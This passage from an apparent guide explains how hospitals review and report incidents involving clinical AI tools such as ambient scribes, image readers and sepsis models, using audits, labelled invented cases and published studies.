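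Hospitals have reasons to delete recordings, which contain private conversations and which a patient's lawyer could demand in a malpractice case. IPCSG's summary describes institutions keeping transcripts long enough for editing but not for most lawsuits. But deletion destroys evidence that could clear a doctor and leaves the hospital unable to measure how often the scribe is wrong. The summary adds that US law may shield transcripts from lawsuits if a hospital uses them strictly for quality improvement.

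NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* allows an organization to delete the recording and transcript after a clinician approves the summary, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. That exception covers reviewing outputs after use. A lawyer quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News* recommends keeping system logs and confidence scores in technical files, separate from the patient's record and from drafts. This would keep the record readable and preserve the logs and scores for reviewers.

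A reasonable compromise is to keep everything for a short, fixed period and let any member of staff stop the deletion when an episode needs review. The period should be longer than the usual gap between visits, since people often notice errors at the next visit. Hospitals also need to ask what records are kept for image tools, because the scan stays in the hospital's archive but the score, threshold and version may exist only in the vendor's log.

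Even people who look for a version number may not find one. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial scribes in *One note in three* but had no version identifier for any of them, so they could only date the notes. A reviewer without a version number should record the exact time of the output and ask the vendor which version was running then.

### Establishing what was true

The reviewer needs an independent standard to judge the AI output against. For a scan, this is usually a reading by a second specialist who cannot see the AI result, the original report or any later scan. The reviewer should mix the scan with several others, some of them normal, because a specialist who receives a single scan from the safety office will guess that someone missed something and search it far harder than anyone would on a night shift.

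If two such readers disagree, a third can decide, but the reviewer should record the disagreement. It is evidence that the finding was hard to see, which matters when judging the radiologist. A later scan or biopsy can also help, although it may show something that developed after the first scan.

To check an AI scribe, the reviewer should listen to the audio, because the transcript is also an output and can be wrong. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, compared transcripts from four scribes with professional transcriptions. The scribes' transcripts averaged 13.9 errors per visit, and about a fifth of these reached the note.

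A recording establishes what people said, which may differ from what was true. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026), a simulation study, two scribes repeated 55% and 60% of an interpreter's mistakes in their notes. A note can therefore match the interpreter's English and still misstate what the patient said. A recording can also lack facts that belong in the note. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) distinguishes content that the software dropped from content that nobody said aloud, such as an examination finding the doctor noticed but did not mention. Unspoken content leaves a gap in the note that the software could not have filled.

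If no good standard remains for judging the output, the reviewer should record that nobody can determine whether it was right, and should not treat the clinician's decision as the correct answer.

### Judging the output, the reliance and the effect

The reviewer records whether the output was right before considering what the clinician did with it, then uses both facts to place the episode in a two-by-two table.

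| | Clinician accepted it | Clinician rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| **Output right** | The tool and the clinician agreed on the correct answer | The clinician lost the benefit of a correct output |
| **Output wrong** | The error got through | The clinician caught the error |

When a clinician accepts a wrong output, the reviewer looks for a check the clinician could have made and, if there was one, asks why it was missed. The clinician may have been rushed, or the screen may have hidden the relevant information. If no such check existed, blaming the clinician will not prevent the next error.

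When a clinician catches a wrong output, the useful information is how she knew it was wrong. Perhaps she remembered the patient's kidney disease, which the tool had not taken into account. Colleagues need to know about that weakness because they may not remember the next patient's history so well. But a nurse who dismisses every alert will dismiss the wrong ones too, without having judged any of them.

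Clinicians often have reasons for rejecting a correct output. They may have seen dozens of false alarms that week, or the alert may have come without an explanation. Rejecting the output can also be a sound decision if everything else they could see pointed the other way.

Reviewers are most likely to skip cases in which a clinician accepted a correct output, but in some of these the clinician was right only by luck. Suppose a nurse believes a sepsis tool is never wrong, when most of its alerts at her hospital are false. She acts on an alert, and this time the patient has sepsis and gets antibiotics early. The reviewer can test her reasoning by asking whether it would also have led her to accept a wrong output. It would have, so her trust was unwarranted despite the good result.

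The table therefore sorts episodes by result, and the reviewer has to judge separately whether the trust was warranted. Reviewers can calculate error rates by counting many episodes in each cell, but not from a single case.

Some episodes can't be recorded as a single acceptance or rejection. If the clinician never opened the output, she did neither, and the problem may be where the tool displays its results. A draft note needs a separate entry for each important statement. A clinician may also agree with an output without relying on it, if she had already reached the same conclusion. The reviewer needs to know whether the clinician viewed a scan before or after the AI did. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care advises clinicians to know this as well, because each order carries risks.

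Last, the reviewer estimates the tool's effect on care. This is partly a guess, so a rating of "likely," "possible" or "unlikely" is precise enough, with a sentence giving the reason.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. A reviewer who knows where a tumor grew will find the faint shadow on the earlier scan obvious. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result. A reviewer may accept that a doctor could not have known better and still rate her decision worse because the patient died.

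The 1,000-patient example from the previous section shows why this is unfair. Of the tool's 884 negative results, two were wrong. Suppose a different doctor received each result, all the patients looked alike, and every doctor sensibly accepted the result. A committee that sees only the two bad outcomes will be tempted to call those two doctors careless, although they did the same thing as the other 882.

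The best protection is to hide the outcome from the reviewer until she has judged the clinician's reliance on the AI. A coordinator prepares a file that ends at the moment of the decision and includes the screen as the clinician saw it. The reviewer writes down what she would have done and whether the clinician's trust was warranted. The coordinator then reveals the outcome, and the reviewer judges harm and the effect on care.

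Hiding the outcome works less well if every case ended badly, because the reviewer will assume the worst, so the coordinator should include episodes that ended well. In a small practice, everyone may already know what happened, but two practices can exchange cases. If they can't, the reviewer can at least list the information available at the time and explain her verdict using only that.

There is good reason to tell the reviewer the outcome before the review ends, but not at the start. A bad outcome can draw attention to a check that nobody had considered, and a reviewer who doesn't know about it may approve a careless routine because everyone follows it. She can still add a missed check to her findings if she learns the outcome late, whereas learning it early means judging the whole case with an ending she cannot forget.

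### Closing, discussing or reporting the case

Any episode that harmed a patient or could have done so needs an incident report, whatever the verdict on the clinician's trust.

The reviewer should take a case to a team meeting if it posed no such risk but colleagues could learn from it, such as when a doctor believed a correct and harmless output for a poor reason. The reviewer can close a case if the output was right or trivially wrong and the clinician had good grounds for her decision. The reviewer should record the reason for closing it in a sentence, because a second closed case with the same minor error may be the start of a pattern.

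It is harder to decide which errors to report when the AI's output is a draft note. An invented dose that a doctor deletes before signing is a near miss, but a full report for every such correction would take more time than the AI scribe saves. A short entry in a shared log is a sensible alternative if the quality program agrees to read it. Errors that the doctor missed before signing should always go into the reporting system.

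### Invented case: a small brain bleed

In this invented case, a 71-year-old woman who takes a blood thinner falls at home and arrives at the hospital with a headache. She has a head scan at 2:10 a.m., and an image tool displays "no bleed detected." The radiologist agrees and signs the report at 2:26 a.m., and the woman goes home. Thirty hours later she returns confused, and a new scan shows a large bleed.

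The reviewer saves the screen display and asks the vendor for its log. The tool had scored the scan 0.38, below its threshold of 0.50. The radiologist saw only the words "no bleed detected," so the reviewer cannot judge her decision by the score. The hospital's log shows that she opened the images at 2:19 and the AI result at 2:24.

Three specialists then read the first scan without the AI result, mixed in with 20 other scans. Two mark a tiny bleed and one does not. The reviewer concludes that the bleed was present but hard to see. The AI output was wrong, and the radiologist accepted it.

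The radiologist writes that she noticed a faint spot that was probably a flaw in the image. She put the chance of a bleed at about 10%, and the tool's clear result settled her doubt. She had read in a hospital memo that the tool detects 95% of bleeds and clears 90% of scans without one. Of 1,000 patients with such a spot, 100 would have a bleed. The tool would miss five of them and correctly clear 810 of the other 900. On those figures, the risk of a bleed after a clear result is 5 in 815, or 0.6%.

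The developer's instructions give a much lower detection rate, 50%, for very small bleeds. At that rate, the tool would miss 50 of the 100 bleeds, and the risk of a bleed after a clear result would be 50 in 860, or 5.8%. The memo omitted the lower rate, and the radiologist could not open the instructions from her workstation.

A second reviewer, who does not know what happened to the patient, judges that the radiologist's trust was warranted given what the hospital had told her. He might have decided otherwise if the memo had included the figure for small bleeds, because a 5.8% risk in a patient on a blood thinner would justify a repeat scan before discharge.

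The radiologist believes she would have asked for a repeat scan if the tool had not reassured her. She wrote this after learning the outcome, so it is weak evidence. One of the three specialists also missed the bleed without AI. The reviewer records the tool's effect on care as possible. She reports the case as an event with harm. She also reports the memo as a hazardous condition, because every radiologist at the hospital has the same false impression of the tool.

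### Invented case: a dose nobody said

This case is also invented. A man who takes 10 mg of lisinopril for high blood pressure sees his doctor, who tells him, "Let's go up on the lisinopril." She prescribes 20 mg. The scribe's draft reads "increase lisinopril to 40 mg daily," and she signs it. On day 24, a colleague renews the prescription from the note and orders 40 mg. A pharmacist notices the sudden increase and calls, and the patient never takes the 40 mg dose.

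The vendor deletes audio after 30 days, so the reviewer has six days left to obtain a copy. She asks for the audio, transcript and draft together. A nurse who has not seen the note listens to the recording and writes down every drug and dose she hears. She hears no dose for lisinopril, and the transcript contains none, but the draft lists 40 mg. The software therefore added the dose when it wrote the draft. From the signed note alone, the reviewer could not have ruled out a typing error by the doctor.

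The doctor had the note open for nine seconds, a minute after entering the correct dose on the prescription screen. She could have caught the error by reading one line, so her trust in the draft was unwarranted, whether or not anyone later renewed the prescription. The reviewer also records that the doctor saw 26 patients that day, because a reminder to read carefully will achieve little if the schedule allows only nine seconds per note.

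The wrong dose changed a colleague's order but did not affect the doctor's own prescription. The reviewer reports a near miss, has the doctor correct the note, and looks for copies of the error elsewhere. In *AI in Clinical Practice*, a presentation at a National Academies workshop in April 2026, Lee warns that an error in a scribe's note can spread to problem lists and patient registries. A later AI summary may then treat the error as confirmed history.

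At the same workshop, Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist at the University of California, San Francisco, described a similar real case in which a patient had serious side effects from the drug tacrolimus. They decided to stop it, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus."

### What studies of scribe errors have found

Researchers who compare scribes' notes with recordings regularly find such errors. Anderson and colleagues played 14 simulated visits to five scribes between December 2024 and February 2025, then checked the notes against lists of key facts. On average, the notes omitted or misstated 26.3% of the facts. Omissions made up 76.3% of the errors, and drug errors were the most common theme. In one visit, the doctor ordered immediate admission and an antibiotic for a patient with pneumonia and sepsis. One scribe's note listed admission as something to consider and the antibiotic as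 a treatment to give if an infection was confirmed.

*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (2025) reports 127 errors in 31 of 44 draft notes from two products, again mostly omissions. Ontario's auditor general reviewed tests of 20 approved scribes on two simulated conversations. Nine scribes invented information, 12 recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed key details about mental health, according to *Doctors Are Using AI Notes That Sometimes Make Sh*t Up* (2026) on the political blog Crooks and Liars.

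Fox and colleagues ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three scribes. AI models flagged possible errors in the 565 resulting notes, and a panel of other AI checks rejected any finding it could reasonably dispute. After this review, 31.3% of the notes still had at least one error. The scribes had no patient records, which probably led them to invent some names and dates. Excluding those two kinds of error, 24.8% of the notes had at least one.

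Their examples show why a reviewer should begin with drugs and allergies. One note halved a paracetamol dose, and another replaced ibuprofen with a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy, which could have kept a useful treatment from someone having a heart attack. Two of the three products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

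There is less evidence from real visits. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked physicians at the University of California, Davis to rate drafts from their own visits. The physicians reported omissions in 18% of 356 drafts and invented content in 11.5%. They judged that 5.3% contained an error, such as an improper drug dose, that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. They worked from memory, usually on the day of the visit, so they would have missed anything the AI scribe had left out and they had forgotten.

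Less is known about how many errors remain in notes after doctors sign them. In Taylor and colleagues' pilot, physicians left 14.9% of 960 drafts unedited, but some of those drafts may have needed no changes. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026) reports that little research has compared real drafts with the notes clinicians signed. The closest evidence is about messages to patients. Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health, a US hospital group, described simulations in which 75% of physicians missed an error in an AI-drafted reply, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026).

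The published rates are hard to compare because researchers count different things. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* cites a review of nearly 13,000 sentences with an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47%. Fox and colleagues point out that the omission rate is a share of transcript sentences, while the hallucination rate is a share of note sentences.

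The reviewer's standard can matter even more than the unit. When Fox and colleagues had the same AI model check the same possible errors, it confirmed 9.3% under strict instructions and 79.0% under lenient ones. Two clinicians also examined 13 possible errors that the panel had rejected and judged all 13 genuine. A hospital that wants to compare reviewed notes should therefore write down what counts as an error before the review starts.

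## Checking a tool across many cases

Reviewers cannot tell from a single case whether a tool deserves trust. A tool that is wrong 1% of the time and one that is wrong 20% of the time will both probably be right about the next patient, so one correct output hardly helps to distinguish them. Reviewers also learn little from one error, because they usually pick a case after something has gone wrong. The missed brain bleed in the previous section would look the same whether the tool missed 5 or 50 of every 100 small bleeds.

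To learn how often a tool is wrong and how often clinicians notice, a hospital has to review a sample of cases chosen without regard to their outcome.

### Drawing the sample

The coordinator starts with a list of every episode in which the tool ran, including those in which it flagged nothing. A list of alerts would leave out the patients the tool missed, and a list of complaints would leave out errors that nobody noticed. Staff tend to choose the cases they remember, so a computer picks episodes at random from the full list. Cases in which the clinician and the tool agreed then have the same chance of selection as the rest.

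The hospital should decide on the sample size, the period and the definition of an error before anyone looks at the cases. A team that can stop whenever it likes may stop when the results look good.

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare misses. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the tool cleared 884 and was wrong about two. A reviewer who opened 100 of those negative results at random would probably find neither. The hospital can instead search its records for patients who came back within 30 days or received the diagnosis later, and review them as a separate group. These cases help explain how misses happen, but reviewers must leave them out of the error rate because they were selected for having gone wrong.

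### An audit of 400 episodes

In this invented audit, a hospital randomly selects 400 cases in which a tool gave a yes-or-no answer. Reviewers compare each answer with an independent standard, as they would in a single case, and then check whether the clinician accepted the tool's answer.

| | Clinician accepted it | Clinician rejected it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output right | 340 | 20 | 360 |
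| Output wrong | 26 | 14 | 40 |
| Total | 366 | 34 | 400 |

Clinicians agreed with the tool in 366 of 400 episodes, or 91.5%, mainly because the tool was usually right. They accepted 26 of its 40 wrong outputs, an over-reliance rate of 65%, and rejected 20 of its 360 right ones, an under-reliance rate of 5.6%. A committee that saw only the agreement rate might think too highly of the tool and the staff, since the rate would have been even higher, at 95%, if clinicians had accepted all 40 wrong outputs.

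Reviewing only the 34 disagreements would find 14 of the 40 errors. The tool was right in the other 20 disagreements, so the committee would likely conclude, wrongly, that staff should trust it more, even though staff already miss nearly two-thirds of its errors.

With a yes-or-no tool, a clinician who rejects a right output ends up with the wrong answer. The clinicians were therefore wrong in 46 episodes, and the tool alone would have been wrong in 40. This difference doesn't justify letting the tool decide, because the 14 errors that clinicians caught may have been the dangerous ones, and the audit cannot show how the clinicians would have done without the tool. They would probably have made some of the 26 accepted errors anyway, as happened in the Spanish trial that ran the AI without showing clinicians its output.

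A hospital that cannot review all 400 episodes can review all 34 disagreements and a random third of the 366 agreements, for a total of 156. Reviewers would expect to find about nine wrong outputs among the 122 sampled agreements. Multiplying by three gives an estimate of 27 among all 366, close to the true 26. This estimate is less precise than a full count, because one error more or fewer in the sample changes it by three.

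Even the full audit gives an imprecise estimate of the over-reliance rate, because it included only 40 wrong outputs. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 78%. A more accurate tool makes fewer errors, so a hospital has to review more episodes to collect enough of them for a useful estimate.

### Why override rates are ambiguous

Many tools log how often staff reject an output, so the override rate is easy to monitor. In the audit, clinicians rejected 34 of 400 outputs, or 8.5%. Suppose clinicians at a second hospital also reject 34 of 400 outputs from the same tool, but all 34 rejected outputs are wrong. Their over-reliance rate is 15% and their under-reliance rate is zero. The two hospitals have the same override rate, even though clinicians at the second are far better at spotting errors.

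Changes in overrides over time are also hard to interpret. Overrides may rise because the tool has become worse, because staff have become better at catching its errors, or because they are tired of it. A fall could mean that an update improved the tool or that staff have stopped checking its output.

The rate is still useful for deciding where to look. If one ward overrides 40% of alerts and the others 10%, somebody should review a sample from that ward. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* (Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues, 2026) proposes that hospitals record whether a clinician was shown each output, what the clinician did next and what happened to the patient, and that they examine overrides by user group. By linking these records, a reviewer could tell a sound override from a careless one. Kirchhoff and colleagues did not test the framework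 on patient data.

### When reviewers find no errors

If a team reviews 300 random cases and finds no errors, the tool's true error rate could still be as high as 1%. This is the upper limit at 95% confidence under the rule of three, which divides three by the number of cases reviewed.

The rule comes from asking how often a tool could err and still produce an error-free sample by luck. If its true error rate is 1%, each case has a 99% chance of being free of error, so the chance that all 300 are is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. At any higher error rate, that chance is smaller. A hospital that runs the tool 40,000 times a year could therefore have 400 errors a year even after an audit of 300 cases found none. To lower the limit to one in 1,000, it would need 3,000 cases without an error.

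The calculation assumes a random sample and reviewers who recognize every error. If they recognize only half, the limit for 300 clean cases doubles to 2%.

Penda Health runs urgent and primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who are not physicians but diagnose and prescribe independently. In February 2024 it introduced AI Consult, which lets a clinician click a button to get a language model's comments on the visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an early audit in which Penda's quality team scored 100 random cases from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). One case had too little documentation to score. The team found none of the other 99 outputs unsafe and gave 64 a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3.

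By the rule of three, finding no harmful outputs in 99 cases allowed for a harmful rate of up to 3%. A larger review of the same service later put the rate at 7.8%. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because at a rate of 7.8%, 99 cases would include no harmful outputs only about three times in 10,000. More likely the reviewers applied a different standard, although the tool or its use may also have changed. In the first audit, Penda's own quality team gave each output one overall score, while in the later review a recruited panel of physicians answered a specific question about harmful recommendations.

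### Harmful advice in the Kenyan clinics

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) drew that larger sample from visits between July and September 2024 in which the clinician had asked AI Consult for its fullest form of advice. Thirty Kenyan physicians trained for half a day, scored practice cases and then reviewed 1,469 encounters. For each encounter, they compared the clinician's first notes, the tool's first response and the final notes.

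The tool did well on most measures. Its management advice matched local guidelines in 99% of encounters. Fifty responses (3.4%) contained invented or inaccurate content. One of them expanded "FGC," which meant "fair general condition," to "female genital circumcision."

The reviewers nevertheless found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, or 7.8%. They rated 37 as major safety concerns and 78 as minor. Unsuitable drugs were the most common problem, followed by failure to mention a critical alternative diagnosis. In 67 of the 115 encounters, the harmful advice entered the final documentation, fully in 25 and partly in 42.

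That is an over-reliance rate of 58%. By the researchers' count, clinicians acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice. They changed nothing in 62% of all encounters, and in 362 encounters they kept to a risky plan despite helpful guidance from the tool. The same clinics had both too much reliance and too little, which an average level of trust would have hidden.

The 58% probably overstates how often the tool misled clinicians. When Agweyu and colleagues rechecked the major concerns, many were matters of judgment. Most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. The wrong treatment then stays in the final notes, but the tool did not introduce it. One reviewer also raised 10 of the 37 major concerns.

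The tool also had a benefit, since clinicians fully or partly removed a risk from their own first notes in 118 encounters after consulting it. Penda's staff searched follow-up records and incident reports for the patients who had received harmful advice and found no injuries. The search could detect harm only if the patient returned or somebody reported it.

Penda then rebuilt the tool. Version 2 runs in the background and displays a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red signal before they continue. Across 39,849 visits, Korom and colleagues compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who did not. Independent physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. Several of the researchers work for Penda or OpenAI, which supplies the language model.

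### The randomized trial and how both results can hold

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested version 2 in a cluster-randomized trial, randomly assigning clinicians rather than individual patients. Between April and July 2025, 103 clinical officers worked with or without the tool, and 9,691 patients took part. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or having a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

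Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the difference was not statistically significant. The raw failure rate was higher with AI while the adjusted odds were lower, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At the largest clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it.

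An expert panel also examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated the advice in 42 as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Most of the advice was sound, so failure to follow good advice was the larger problem in this set.

The safety review and the trial can both be right because they measured different things. The safety reviewers judged whether written advice could cause harm. The trial researchers counted patients whose treatment failed within two weeks, and about 98% of patients avoided this with or without AI. A mistake in the notes will often make no difference if the illness clears up anyway.

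This is also numerically possible. Harmful advice entered the notes in 67 of 1,469 encounters, or 4.6%. The same share in the trial would have affected about 214 of the patients whose clinicians had the tool. If one in 50 of them had a treatment failure as a result, that would add about four failures to a group that had 102. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a much larger change, a halving of the failure rate from 2% to 1%. Better decisions for other patients could also have offset four failures, or many more.

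The tool had changed as well. Version 2 had new instructions and a different display, so the 7.8% from version 1 may not apply to it.

Neither result rules out rare, serious harm. The trial recorded 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and independent reviewers linked none of them to the tool. But by the rule of three, finding no tool-linked events among 4,693 patients is still consistent with a rate as high as about one in 1,600. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to establish safety against rare harms.

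### Comparing groups of patients

Reviewers can use the same sample to compare groups of patients. Suppose 40 of the 400 patients in the invented audit spoke through an interpreter. The tool was wrong for eight of them (20%) and for 32 of the other 360 (9%). The overall error rate of 10% is half the rate for patients who used an interpreter.

Eight errors in 40 patients are too few for a firm conclusion, because the confidence interval for that group's error rate runs from about 10% to 35%. A hospital that compares 20 groups will usually find one that looks unusual by chance. It should therefore name the groups it cares about in advance and treat a worrying result as a reason to draw a larger sample from that group. Missing information can also limit the check. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an audit that had poor demographic data.

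The comparison should cover kinds of care as well as kinds of people. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a sepsis tool on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital system. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool has an AUC of 1.0.

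Under the most common research definition of sepsis, the tool's AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted to the hospital from the emergency department. The overall figure was higher because it included 135,163 emergency visits that ended without admission, mostly by patients who were easy to tell apart from people with sepsis. Doctors on the wards need the tool to sort the admitted patients, who are harder to tell apart. The AUC was slightly higher for Black patients (0.92) than for white patients (0.88), and white patients had sepsis more often.

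### Watching for drift

An audit describes only the period it covers. Afterwards the hospital may buy a new scanner, change how nurses record temperatures or begin treating sicker patients, and the developer may update the software. Any of these can cause drift, as can a change in how clinicians respond to the tool.

A control chart helps staff tell drift from ordinary variation. They plot the error rate from each month's random sample on a chart with a line at the usual rate and limits above and below it. The limits are usually three standard errors from the line. A standard error is the typical difference between the error rate in a sample of that size and the true rate.

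If the usual error rate is 10% and the hospital reviews 400 episodes a month, the standard error is the square root of 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 400, or 1.5 percentage points. The limits, set three standard errors either side of the usual rate, are 5.5% and 14.5%. A monthly rate of 13% is within normal variation, but the hospital should investigate a rate of 16%. With only 100 reviews a month, the limits widen to 1% and 19%, so the error rate could nearly double without crossing them.

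Slow drift may never cross a limit, so staff also look for runs of months above the centre line. If nothing had changed, a run of eight would happen by chance only once in 256 times. Marking the date of each software update on the chart makes it easier to see whether a rise began with one.

Reviewing hundreds of cases every month is expensive. Between audits, a hospital can watch figures that need no reviewer, such as the number of alerts per 100 patients, the spread of scores and the share of patients with missing laboratory results. If results stop reaching a sepsis tool, the share with missing results will jump the same day. These figures can show that something has changed, but not whether the change is for the worse. In the Kenyan comparison, the share of visits with an initial red signal fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues concluded that clinicians had learned to avoid the mistakes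 that triggered the signal, but a monitoring team might have suspected that the tool had stopped catching problems.

Dutta and colleagues calculated the sepsis tool's performance every week for more than five months and detected no decline, although nobody updated the model. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a longer study in which the performance of a tool that predicts kidney injury drifted unevenly, and updating the model could improve it. They advise hospitals to set limits in advance and decide what to do if a tool crosses one, such as restricting its use or going back to an earlier version.

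### The Epic sepsis model since 2021

The best-known case of local checking is that of a sepsis tool from Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic health records. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the tool on 38,455 hospitalizations, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63, well below the figure Epic had reported. According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the tool missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms.

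Epic disputed the study, partly over what counts as sepsis. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other outside tests of the first version gave AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* reports that Epic's other prediction tools also performed less well, and less consistently, in outside tests than in the company's own.

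Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and hospitals can train it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared both versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. For a fair comparison, they set each version's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

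| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, lowest to highest site | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value, lowest to highest site | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version was better at every site, but at least 74% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis by the study's definition. The threshold needed to detect 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many more patients than it expected.

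The results also depend on what researchers count. In the table's positive predictive values, a flagged patient counts as a true positive if they developed sepsis at any later point in the stay. But a nurse answering an alert needs to know whether sepsis is likely in the next few hours. When Wong and colleagues counted every score above the threshold, only 2% to 4% were followed by sepsis within four hours.

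Their figures may still overstate the tool's performance. At Epic's recommendation, they excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour without a blood count result, 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Their definition of sepsis also required that clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt clinicians to do both, so a tool already in use can make its own alerts more likely to count as correct. If nobody recognized or treated a patient's sepsis, the tool was not counted as having missed it.

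At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 without showing clinicians its scores, so its alerts could not prompt the cultures and antibiotics that counted as evidence of sepsis. They evaluated the same tool on the same patients under three definitions of sepsis, and the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 and the number of sepsis cases from 2,366 to 5,832. At one threshold, under the definition that researchers favor, the tool caught 82% of cases, and 11% of its flags were correct.

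These tests show that the tool and researchers' methods for evaluating it have improved, but neither test measured whether alerts save lives. Epic told Wong and colleagues that, as of August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used version 2, while more than 100 organizations still used version 1.

### Radiology discrepancy review and the national registry

Radiology departments compared readings long before they had AI. In a discrepancy review, a second radiologist examines a scan that a colleague has already reported and notes any difference. This often happens during ordinary work, because a radiologist reading a new scan usually looks at the previous one. In RADPEER, a program of the American College of Radiology, the second radiologist grades the earlier report by whether she agrees with it, whether any miss was understandable, and whether the miss was likely to matter to the patient.

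The same routine can test an AI tool if the department records what the tool displayed for the earlier scan. It can catch errors that the tool and the first radiologist shared, which an override log can't. But it covers only patients who return for another scan, and they are often sicker than those who don't. The second radiologist may also know what the new scan shows. The department should therefore add a random sample of scans on which the tool and the radiologist agreed, and have someone read them without seeing either result.

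One department may take years to collect enough errors to recognize a pattern. The College's AI registry, Assess-AI, pools data from many sites. It collects the tools' outputs along with radiologists' findings and details of the examination, and participating sites can compare their results with those of others. If agreement between a tool and radiologists dropped at every site that installed the same update, that would suggest a problem with the software. A drop at only one site would suggest a local cause, such as a new scanner.

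However, the registry compares the tool's output with the radiologist's report, so it measures agreement. In the 400-episode audit, that measure would have given the tool a score of 91.5% and counted as successes the 26 errors that clinicians accepted. A hospital that joins still needs independent readings of some of the cases in which the tool and the radiologist agreed.

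## Writing the incident report

Most incident reports about AI will come from people who have done no formal review, such as a nurse whose alert never arrived or a pharmacist who has just caught a wrong dose. They need to know what to report, where to send it and what to write.

### What to report

Staff should report any harm or near miss in which an output may have played a part. They don't need to prove that it did. If an output was on the screen or in the note, or was missing when they expected one, that is reason enough to mention it.

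Recurring wrong outputs also need a report, even if someone has corrected each one, because the next person may not notice the error. A change in how a tool behaves needs one too, for example if a scribe starts leaving out family history or an image reader suddenly flags twice as many scans. Staff may not know whether the developer has updated the software, so they should give the date they first noticed the change.

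Missing and late outputs are easy to overlook. The newsletter that carried the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (2025) also described a hospital pager failure that did not involve AI. A nurse realized that her pager was not receiving heart alarms for a patient with an irregular rhythm. She sent test pages to her colleagues and found that none of the unit's pagers worked. The failure affected the whole hospital, but no other unit had noticed. If a sepsis tool stopped issuing alerts, staff could miss the failure in the same way. A late output can be as useless as a missing one, for example if a brain scan is flagged an hour after the patient has gone home.

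Too many outputs can also cause harm. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority mentions a new AI monitoring program that overwhelmed staff with notifications and reportedly delayed their response to an urgent finding.

### Where to set the threshold

Nobody could write or read a full report on every scribe error. Physicians in the University of California, Davis study found potentially serious errors in 5.3% of drafts. At that rate, a hospital where 100 doctors each see 20 patients a day would have 106 of these drafts a day. If each report took ten minutes, the doctors would together spend almost 18 hours a day writing them. Reporting lesser errors too would take far longer. Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health said his group's scribe evaluations found several errors in each patient encounter, according to Healthcare Innovation.

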